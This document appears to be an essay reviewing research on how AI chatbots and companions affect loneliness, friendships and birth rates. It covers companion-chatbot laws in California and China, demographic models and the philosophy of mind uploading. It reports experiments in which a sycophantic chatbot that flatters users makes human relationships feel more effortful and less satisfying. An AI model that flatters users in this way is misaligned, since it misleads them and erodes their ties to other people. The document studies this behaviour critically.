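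The two-week group's average time spent socialising rose by 0.13 standard deviations more than the other group's. This difference was not statistically significant, but its growth over the two weeks was. The researchers found no significant change in working time, emotional state or general well-being.

People become less lonely when they lose a tool for writing emails, perhaps partly because practical questions give them a reason to talk to each other. Someone who rings their mother for a recipe ends up talking to her, even if loneliness wasn't the reason for the call. In written answers at the end of the trial, about 8% of the two-week group mentioned asking people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 19% described seeking out interaction in general. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from their devices. About 42% said that their social lives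 had changed little or not at all.

Lost time does not fully explain the benefit of giving up AI, because the people who spent the most time with it each day did not benefit most. The benefit was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, whatever their daily use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Someone who has used it for years may no longer think to ask colleagues or relatives.

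Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also said they were using AI less than the others, though usage records from participants who shared them showed no significant difference.

This is the best evidence that ordinary AI use reduces contact, because the researchers assigned people at random. But participants knew how long they had gone without AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The groups also dropped out at different rates. In the group that gave up AI for two weeks, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the group that gave it up for a day, probably because the bonus for staying off AI was $80 for two weeks and less than $6 for a day. The researchers corrected for this in a separate analysis and got similar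 results. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81% had followed the rules completely.

A more important limitation is that the trial recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone whose chatbot is their only confidant would probably refuse. So although the trial shows that AI can displace human contact even when nobody uses it for company, it provides little evidence about what would happen if the loneliest users lost their AI companions. The gap-filling hypothesis could still be right for them.

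### What flattery does to other relationships

AI can also change what people think of their friends without changing how often they see them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants to test whether sycophancy has this effect. They built a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever users thought, and a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without taking sides. Both used the same version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

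Ibrahim and colleagues found that a group of 228 people wanted far more understanding and reassurance from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much practical advice from either. In a separate group of 391, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot found it more understanding and reassuring than others found the neutral one, but no more informative. Flattery therefore makes AI better at giving the emotional support that people usually seek from friends.

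A sycophantic chatbot can also make people less inclined to go to those friends. Another 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots, and then imagined discussing it with the person they had named. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Both effects were larger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

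The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Those assigned to a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. People in the sycophantic group ended up almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The gap between those two ratings was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

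But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so there was no displacement in the sense of reduced contact. Three weeks is a short time in which to drop a friend, so this may have been an early stage of displacement. People may also have kept meeting their friends but talked to them less about their problems, which might make the friendships shallower even if they met as often.

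Satisfaction seems to have fallen because participants compared people with the AI. Participants in the neutral group rated people 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether the flattery had turned users against the people they were complaining about, but in an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more.

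Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the trial shows that flattery caused these effects. The trial also had a group that used no AI, but its main comparison was between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, so the difference in satisfaction doesn't show that AI users in general are less content with their friends than they would be without AI. The researchers also chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The effects are probably smaller when people ask about practical matters such as train times.

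The effects in the three-week trial were no stronger for people with weaker social networks, which is evidence against the idea that only isolated people need to worry about sycophancy.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhao and colleagues studied people who mostly wanted help with tasks, and Ibrahim and colleagues chose the topics people discussed. Zhang and colleagues instead followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other invented personalities. They surveyed 1,182 users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

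People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to reveal more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

However, about a quarter of those who returned for the second survey (108 of 439) had quit the platform. Intensive users were more likely to continue, but those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else. If companionship were exceptionally hard to give up, more of these users should have stayed.

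At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time. More time with people went with higher well-being, at 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. Multiplying the two gives the size of the supposed path from chatbots through lost company to lower well-being:

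−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

This is only a fiftieth of a standard deviation. It is also a correlation, so the cause could run the other way. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. A user who turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away would produce the same pattern as one who began using it and then neglected their friends.

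Another problem is that about 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers had recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers used a statistical correction for such differences, but it cannot show what happened to the people who dropped out. The subtitle of *Living with AI Companions* says that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". Two surveys can show that companionship predicts lower well-being, but they cannot establish that lower human interaction is the reason.

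### How companions can relieve loneliness and still cause it

Zhang and colleagues cite several short-term experiments and field studies, including De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), as evidence that AI companions make people less lonely. But they also cite Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), which followed people over time, as evidence linking companion use with greater loneliness.

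These findings can both be true. A hypothetical man comes home from work with a loneliness of 6 on a ten-point scale, and an hour with a chatbot lowers it by 2 points for the evening. But because he has the chatbot, he turns down a few invitations, and his loneliness when he gets home rises by 0.1 points a week. After 20 weeks he comes home at 8, and the chatbot brings him down to 6.

A researcher who measured the user's loneliness before and after a chat would find the same 2 points of relief in week 20 as in week 1. The user would be right to believe each evening that the chatbot had helped, but by week 20 he is as lonely after a chat as he used to be before one. He would find this hard to notice because he feels the relief within an hour, while his loneliness rises by only 0.1 points a week, which is too little to feel.

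The chats could also make him less lonely over time. If they gave him the confidence to accept more invitations, his loneliness when he came home, before he opened the app, might fall by 0.1 points each week and reach 4 after 20 weeks. An hour-long experiment can't show whose loneliness would rise over time and whose would fall, because the app gives the same relief on any given evening in both cases.

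For people who use AI mostly for tasks, the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that contact with other people declines slightly over time. The evidence is weaker for people who use AI as a companion. The year-long Character.AI study also suggests a decline, but it can't separate cause from effect. None of these studies randomly assigned people to use a companion and then measured their contact with others a year later.

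Some evidence suggests that companions are less addictive than their reputation implies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games and predicted that people would not keep using the chatbot more than the games after the study ended. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind in which the word games were more habit-forming over a four-week follow-up. This is reassuring about people who start using a companion because a researcher asked them to, but those who seek one out may differ. The 2026 paper also mentions a sample of chatbot users in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, and suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress.

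Taking an AI companion away from someone who relies on it could do more harm than the companion does by displacing human contact. A sensible policy would therefore preserve the immediate relief companions provide and try to change their slow effect on people's social lives.

### What designers could change

Making chatbots less sycophantic has the best experimental support. Letting users choose how agreeable their chatbot is may not be enough, because they tend to choose flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and pick one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that preventing these effects will depend mainly on changing the models. A company that makes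 its chatbot less sycophantic may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to consider regulation.

A chatbot could also encourage users to talk to other people, for example by suggesting that they ask a colleague about a problem at work or by asking whether they have shared a piece of news with their sister. Zhang and colleagues propose companions that join conversations among friends, partners or relatives, so that the user doesn't have to leave the group to talk to the AI. These ideas are plausible, but the studies here did not test whether people who are prompted to call a friend do so.

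The interviews by Chen and Hiniker suggest that clumsy prompts can backfire. One woman told a chatbot that she loved it, and it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She found this painful and kept trying for three or four days, until it agreed to a relationship. A man described how bad it felt when his companion reminded him mid-conversation that it was an AI. A reminder can be useful even if it hurts. But people who feel rejected by one chatbot can easily find another, so a rule that covers only some products may just move them to products it doesn't cover.

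Some users would welcome help limiting their use. The student who had stopped joining her friends' calls used to shut her phone in a drawer so she could study without texting her companion. A limit she set for herself in advance might have worked too.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as one of the first such laws, alongside one in New York, and the first with protections designed for minors. Chatbots must remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI, according to TechInformed, and companies must have procedures for conversations about self-harm. People injured by a company's violation can sue. Annual reporting begins on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

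California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Companies must either determine the age of every user or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The package of child-safety bills that Newsom signed also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Session limits directly restrict the time users spend with a chatbot, which reminders leave up to them.

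China's rules address displacement most explicitly. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa. The rules also come close to banning harmful sycophancy, since providers may not pander to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.

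Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. When any user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them prominently that the replies come from an AI. The provider must also let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to stop them.

The rules require a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. Either way, a person who chats for ten minutes twelve times a day would use the service for two hours and never see the reminder. California's three-hour reminders have the same weakness.

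The Chinese rules also exclude work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. This makes sense if the danger lies in virtual romance, but the clearest experimental evidence that AI reduces contact comes from people who mainly used ChatGPT for productivity, which is close to the use the rules exclude. Regulating that effect would be hard without also discouraging ordinary uses such as looking up a recipe.

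Fines under the Chinese rules are small: up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan when a violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a large company much more. The rules also encourage providers to develop AI companionship for elderly people, some of whom have so few visitors that a chatbot could displace little human contact.

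## Robot partners, children and the birth rate

If enough people chose machines over partners and children, births would fall and humanity could dwindle without anyone wanting it to. For the decline to continue, robots would also have to do the work of the missing people. Otherwise, the shortage of workers might push societies to change course.

### The argument over robot lovers

David Levy, a chess master who became an expert on AI, made the best-known case for machine partners in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007). He predicted that by about 2050 people would fall in love with robots, have sex with them and marry them. He noted that people already form attachments to pets and electronic toys. He also argued that engineers could build robots to meet the conditions that psychologists say lead people to fall in love, such as similarity and being liked in return. A robot's lack of desire need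 not put men off sex with it, he argued, because men already pay prostitutes who they know don't desire them.

Levy expected people to keep having relationships with each other. He thought robots would be the only sexual partners of a few groups, such as the very shy, and an occasional novelty for many others. Even if he was right, the effect on births might be small, because people who struggle to find a partner already have fewer children than average.

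So far, the romance has arrived well ahead of the robots, because a romantic chatbot needs no body.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, objected in *Alone Together* (2011) that a robot can only perform affection. She worried that people who get used to a companion with no needs of its own will find other people too demanding. The sycophancy experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues support part of this, since flattered users expected a talk with a friend to take more effort.

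Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, attacked Levy's use of prostitution as a model. A man who buys sex can ignore what the woman feels, and Richardson argued that robots designed for such men would encourage them to treat women as things. The account of one man interviewed by Chen and Hiniker gives this some support. After a relationship with an AI companion he had created, he wanted a human partner to be "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. Another man thought his AI companion had made him a better boyfriend by encouraging him to talk to other people, which his former girlfriend had disliked.

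John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who teach business ethics, object to humanlike robots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Should Replace Beasts of Burden, Not Humans, Tepper Faculty Argues*, they think these robots tempt people to swap complicated human relationships for deficient ones with machines. They want workplace robots to look nothing like people, and they want workers to help train them, much as people once trained donkeys and horses. Trainers learn an animal's limits, and Hooker and Kim expect that workers who see a robot's limits will find it harder to treat it as a person.

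Their own examples suggest that appearance matters less than they think. Boomer, a simple bomb-disposal robot that did not interact with soldiers, received a funeral with a 21-gun salute after an explosion in Iraq destroyed it. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation gave five mail robots a retirement party. People with dementia have become attached to a robot seal. If people can grow fond of a mail robot, a rule against humanlike faces would not prevent attachment, and it would not affect chatbots at all. The advice about training is more promising, because it deals with what people believe about the machine.

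### Humanoid robots on sale in 2026

Companies shipped about 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts the number above 22,000. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a forecast of close to 60,000 robots and $1.6 billion in revenue for the whole year, or roughly $27,000 per robot and one new robot for every 130,000 people.

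Few of these robots can be anyone's partner. In Counterpoint's count, more than 60% were for entertainment and performance or for research and producing data, 13% were for manufacturing, and 5% were for warehouses and logistics. That leaves less than 22%, or fewer than about 5,000 robots, for every other use. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but the two firms may be labelling the same machines differently, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre could be counted as either entertainment or commercial use.

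Sex robots are harder to count, because a talking doll that can't walk may not qualify as a humanoid. In *Artificial intelligence must not be allowed to replace the imperfection*, Adib-Moghaddam (2021) wrote that robotic dolls were "selling out fast as substitute partners" and that demand for robot spouses seemed high all over the world. The evidence was a man in China who had married a doll and a woman in France who had "married" a robot, which is too little to support a worldwide claim.

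Robots are even further from raising children. Daniel Hess, a campaigner for higher birth rates, points out in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that no robot can replace a babysitter, even though AI can solve problems no mathematician has solved. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain, who thought that within ten years machines could take over 44% of the time people spend on housework but only 28% of the time they spend on care.

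Help of this kind could raise births. Adserà, an economist who studies population, notes that an unequal division of housework discourages women from having children, so a machine that did the laundry might make a second child more appealing. Song, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Helps When Robot Fits*, found that showing people in China a baby robot improved their attitude to having children. A better attitude straight after seeing a cute robot is weak evidence that they would have more children, but it is some reason not to assume that every humanlike machine puts people off parenthood.

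### Whether AI partners keep people single

No study appears to have measured whether people with AI partners go on to have fewer human partners or fewer children. A 2026 review, *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes research on AI romance as at an early stage and reliant on observational data. The closest evidence is about people's intentions.

Jia-Lin Zhao, Ru Jia and colleagues surveyed 503 people in China who had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year, mostly through romance games. Dolan (2025), in *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?*, reports that users who felt close to the character, or wished it were real, were less inclined to marry a person, while those who enjoyed the relationship and felt competent in it had more positive views of marriage. More immersed users were also more likely to endorse traditional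 norms about marriage, which the researchers had not expected. A single survey cannot rule out that people who already had little interest in marriage were more drawn to virtual partners.

In *Simulated Soulmates*, an Institute for Family Studies survey of partnered young Americans, Willoughby and colleagues also report that regular users of romantic AI were 46% less likely to be in a stable human relationship, but were more satisfied with their relationships. They suggest that AI soothes people's frustrations while quietly undermining the relationship. It is just as possible that people in unstable relationships turn to AI for comfort. The survey covered only people who already had partners, so it can't show whether AI stops couples from forming.

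AI partners could also keep people single by making their users less attractive to others. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39. Two in five said they would refuse to date someone who used an AI companion app, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). But the same disapproval may deter people from using these apps, and people who say in a survey that they would refuse might not do so in practice. Many users with human partners also don't tell them about the app.

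Someone who loses interest in human romance may still marry. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said nobody in her life compared to her AI companion. Because she had already experienced an ideal relationship, she thought she could accept any marriage her family arranged, even a loveless one, as long as it did not harm her or her interests. She might therefore have as many children as she would have had without the AI companion.

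Having a partner is associated with wanting children. *The Influence of Partnership Status on Fertility Intentions* used survey data on childless men in nine European countries and childless women in eleven, and found that in most of these countries those with a partner were more likely to intend to have a child. This must be partly because people who want children look for partners. If those who choose AI partners are disproportionately people who did not want children, the number of births lost would be smaller than the number of couples lost.

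### China's birth rate and the new rules

People connect AI partners with births most often in China. The Economist's *Young Chinese are turning to AI chatbots for friendship and love* gives the country's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates held through her life, as 1.0 in 2024. When the rules on companion services took effect in July 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed or suspended popular companion features. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that she thought the government wanted women to have babies instead, in a story Fortune published as *'I still miss him'* (2026).

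Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says Chinese regulators worry that chatbots could take people "out of the marriage market", according to ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the official aim of the rules is to curb emotional dependency. Officials may well be worried about both, but their worry about births is not evidence that chatbots reduce them.

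The timing suggests that companion chatbots are at most a small part of China's problem. The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026) reports that the population fell in 2025 for the fourth year running, to 1.405 billion. The decline therefore began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Babies conceived after the July app closures will be born from about April 2027, but the birth figures won't clearly show the closures' effect, because users are already moving to other apps and the government has several other policies meant to raise births. Song said she had no desire for children, so taking away her chatbot would probably not change her mind.

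### Why birth rates are already low

A population needs a fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without migration. The figure is above 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. The United Nations estimated the world's rate at 2.2 to 2.3 in 2024. The rate was about 1.6 in the United States and 0.75 in South Korea.

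Work and money have the best-documented effects on births. Adserà reviews evidence that unemployment and insecure contracts lower fertility, and that losses of manufacturing jobs have reduced marriage and births, especially among less educated men. Mothers also suffer a lasting loss of income that childless women don't. Adserà expects AI to affect births in four ways, through jobs, fertility treatment, dating apps and people's ideas about parenthood, none of which involves AI companions.

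No single economic explanation fits everywhere. The sociologist Alice Evans, quoted by Fortune (2025), points out that fertility is collapsing in very different economies. In Sweden and Finland, childlessness is highest among the most disadvantaged, which does not fit the idea that well-educated women are choosing careers over families. Evans puts more weight on loneliness and screens. Michael Platt, a professor at the Wharton School, similarly argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *Fertility Rates Are Declining. Is Tech to Blame?* that phones take up time people could spend meeting someone to start a family with.

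Hess cites research linking the spread of television to lower birth rates, including in Brazil, where soap operas showed small families. If watching fictional people can change how many children viewers have, talking to an AI partner every evening might too. Hess admits that his forecast for AI is speculation, but dismissing it outright would be a mistake.

### How fast a population would shrink

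Suppose the fertility rate were 1.6 everywhere, and 10% of people then took AI partners and had half as many children as they otherwise would. The rate would fall to

1.6 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 1.52.

Each generation would be about 72% (1.52/2.1) as large as the one before it, compared with 76% at the old rate. After four generations, or about 120 years, the newest generation would be 27% as large as the first, instead of 34%. The total population would fall more slowly at first, because the older, larger generations would still be alive.

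To fall from 8 billion to a thousand people, the population has to shrink by a factor of 8 million. The number of generations this takes is

n = ln(8,000,000) / ln(2.1/1.52) ≈ 49.

With 30 years to a generation, that is about 1,500 years, nearly as long as the time since the western Roman Empire fell.

| Who takes an AI partner | Fertility rate | Cohort size after four generations | Time to fall from 8 billion to 1,000 |
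|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.6 | 34% | About 1,750 years |
| 10% of people | 1.52 | 27% | About 1,500 years |
| Everyone | 0.8 | 2% | About 500 years |

The assumption that AI partners halve the number of children is made up, but it makes little difference in the table when only a tenth of people have one. Most of the decline in the second row would happen anyway, because a fertility rate of 1.6 is already well below the replacement rate of 2.1. The rate in the last row, where everyone has an AI partner, is slightly higher than South Korea's in 2024, which was that low for other reasons.

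A fall to 2% of the starting cohort size in 120 years would still be a catastrophe for schools, pensions and most towns. Plenty of people would be left to notice the problem and respond to it, though they might not succeed. RAND, an American research institute, found that a decade of Chinese policies to raise births, including the end of the one-child limit, had failed to reverse the decline.

### Groups that keep having children

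The calculation above applies the same fertility rate to everyone in every generation. In reality, some groups have many more children than others, and the average would rise above 1.52 as those groups became a larger share of the population.

Suppose 99% of people have a fertility rate of 1.52, while the other 1% belong to communities with a rate of 3. The large group shrinks to 72% of its size each generation, and the small one grows by 43%. After seven generations, the small group accounts for most newborns. The total size of each generation falls to a low of about 22% of the original, so humanity would never come close to a thousand people. It then rises, returning to its original level about thirteen generations, or 390 years, after the start.

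The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid many kinds of technology, are a real example. Those who won't own a phone are unlikely to take up chatbot partners. Hess notes that the Amish have the highest fertility of any group in the United States, and that it is highest among those who avoid phones completely.

Communities with high birth rates grow only if enough children keep their parents' way of life. If nobody joins from outside, a community with a fertility rate of 3 grows only when more than 70% of its children stay and have families as large as their parents', since the replacement rate is about 2.1 (2.1/3 = 0.7). If AI companions drew away a third of its young people, the community would shrink. Over several centuries, many groups might lose their young this way. But humanity would die out only if every group did, and a group that kept its children would make up a growing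 share of later generations.

The same thing would happen within ordinary populations if a preference for AI partners ran in families. The 10% who took AI partners in the worked example would produce only about 5% of the next generation's children. If children had the same preference as their parents, the share with AI partners would roughly halve each generation. If they instead picked it up from friends or advertising, the share could stay at 10% or grow.

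### How ageing brings in robots

The firmest evidence is that a shortage of young people leads to more machines, whereas the popular story is that machines cause a shortage of children. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries' use of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

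The reason is that factories depend on younger and middle-aged workers for physical tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a firm automates a task when

W/A > P,

where W is the worker's wage, A is how much the worker produces compared with a machine, and P is the cost of renting the machine. If a worker costs $30 an hour and does as much as 1.5 machines, the firm will use a machine that costs less than $20 an hour. When such workers become scarce and their wage rises to $36, machines costing up to $24 are worth using too.

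A correlation between ageing and robots could have other causes. For example, robots might have deterred young immigrants, leaving a country older. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later robots could not have affected, and found nearly the same relationship. Robot adoption was also correlated with current and expected ageing rather than past ageing. They found no similar effect on manual machine tools or computers, which suggests that firms were replacing scarce workers rather than buying more equipment of every kind.

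Robots can in turn affect families. Adserà cites research by Anelli and colleagues (2024), which found that robots worsened American men's job prospects and made them less marriageable, and that more births took place outside marriage. So fewer births could bring more robots, which could lead to fewer marriages. This loop runs through wages and would operate even if people never formed romantic relationships with robots.

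If robots keep a shrinking country prosperous, its government may also feel less pressure to help people have children. But industrial robots can relieve only some labour shortages. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing drove automation in manufacturing but not in services. Old people need a lot of care, so a country with few young people could still be short of nurses even if its factories had all the robots they needed.

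## Replacing one's own body and brain

An old person who needs care might prefer a new body to a robot nurse. Surgeons already replace hips, heart valves and eye lenses, and people still regard the patient as the same person. Replacing the brain is different because memory and character depend on it. Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. It could greatly extend the person's life or end it, depending on whether the mind in the computer is still the same person.

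### Moravec's operation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the best-known version in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from it. The patient is awake, with only the skull numbed. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. A cable connects the hand to a computer.

The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue and records the signals passing between its neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, gives it the same inputs as the tissue, and adjusts it until its outputs almost match the tissue's. So far the patient is alive and has lost nothing, as with any brain scan.

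The patient then gets a button. While they press it, electrodes override the layer's own signals and send the program's instead. Moravec expects the patient to feel no difference. Almost everyone would agree that the patient survives this step, since people survive strokes that destroy more tissue, and releasing the button restores the original connection. But the patient's report can't show whether some experience has gone missing. If the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, the parts that produce speech receive the same input, so the patient will report no difference either way.

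Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper to start on the next layer. Anyone who believes a person needs a living brain must think the patient dies at some point during the procedure, but will struggle to say at which layer.

Eventually the skull is empty, though the body is still alive. When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes in a new robot body. The patient has changed bodies if a person is a continuing mind, but if a person is a living organism, the patient has died and something that remembers being them has woken up.

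In an earlier version, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), the surgeon replaced clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so at one clump per second the operation would take 27 years.

### Scanning and copying

Moravec also offered a quicker method "for the squeamish", in which a machine scans the whole brain at once and makes a new mind from the scan. If the scan leaves the brain unharmed, the original person survives, and two people then have the same memories of life before the scan.

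Moravec thought the original and the copy would be the same person. On his view, which he called pattern identity, a person is the pattern and process in their head and body rather than the material. He compared a person to a message, which remains one message however many books it is printed in. Two running copies would gradually become different people as their experiences diverged, so he thought destroying one immediately would lose nothing important, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

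The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives a reason to doubt that a person survives whenever their pattern does. If someone killed Chalmers but spared a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, Chalmers would be dead even though his pattern survived. Moravec dismissed a similar fear, of dying when a recent backup exists, as a leftover from a past in which everyone had only one copy. That may explain the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

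Chalmers bases an argument against uploading on a case in which the original survives. A clinic uploads Dave without harming him, leaving a BioDave and a DigiDave. BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could make DigiDave Dave. If it could not, uploading that destroys the brain would kill Dave.

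He also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same job. Losing 1% does not seem enough to turn him into someone else, so for every month n from 0 to 99,

Dave after n + 1 months = Dave after n months.

Together, these steps imply that the Dave of month 100, who has no biological brain left, is the original Dave. If he can survive the replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours or minutes. Speeding it up further leads to replacing the whole brain at once, which is the destructive uploading that the first argument counted as death, so the two arguments can't both be right.

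A familiar weakness of the month-by-month argument is that small changes can add up, just as men go bald even though losing one hair never makes a man bald. Survival might also come in degrees, so that Dave mostly survives any one month but hardly survives all 100. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, so on this view ordinary life might be slowly killing us too. This reply is less convincing to someone who thinks survival depends on living tissue, because the brain replaces its matter with more living tissue, while the surgeons use nonliving parts.

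Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind and says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* argues that people could survive only gradual uploading, roughly because each state of a continuing system causes the next, whereas a scanner builds a new system from a record. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods are equivalent as far as identity is concerned. They are probably right that speed alone can't matter, but the difference between keeping a system running and starting another still might.

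### What survival requires

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological connection to someone in the future, rather than identity. If surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into different bodies, and both people woke up with the original person's memories, they couldn't both be the original, because they would be two people and the original was one. Yet having two successors would hardly be as bad as having none, since the original person would be psychologically connected to both. On this view, someone about to be scanned doesn't need to work out which of the two results will be them.

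The table shows what the main views imply, assuming uploads are conscious. On a closest-continuer view, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them.

| View of survival | Moravec's operation | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that spares the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living organism | The patient dies with the body | The patient dies | The patient lives on, and the upload is someone else |
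| A person is a continuing mind | The patient survives | The patient probably survives | Both have a claim to be the patient |
| A person is their closest continuer | The patient survives | The patient survives as the upload | The patient survives as the original |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |

In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death. Among those with a psychological view, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

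### Whether the upload would be conscious

None of this helps if the computer has no experiences. Chalmers argues that it would have them, again by imagining gradual replacement. As circuits replace neurons, consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay. It seems very unlikely to vanish suddenly, since a whole inner life would then depend on one tiny component. If it faded, the patient might see colours turn to grey while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, because every part of the brain would still send the usual signals. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so out of touch with their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would stay, and that it depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of.

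The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Perhaps a simulated brain likewise produces the right outputs without any experience. Chalmers accepts the point about rain but thinks consciousness is different because of the argument about fading. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can reject that step. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, who have lost their sight through brain damage, insist that they can see. The syndrome weakens Chalmers's argument but doesn't refute it, because these patients' brains are malfunctioning, while everything in the brain of the patient he describes works as before.

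The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does. If it can't, Moravec's surgeon might at least find out, because the signals on the screen wouldn't match.

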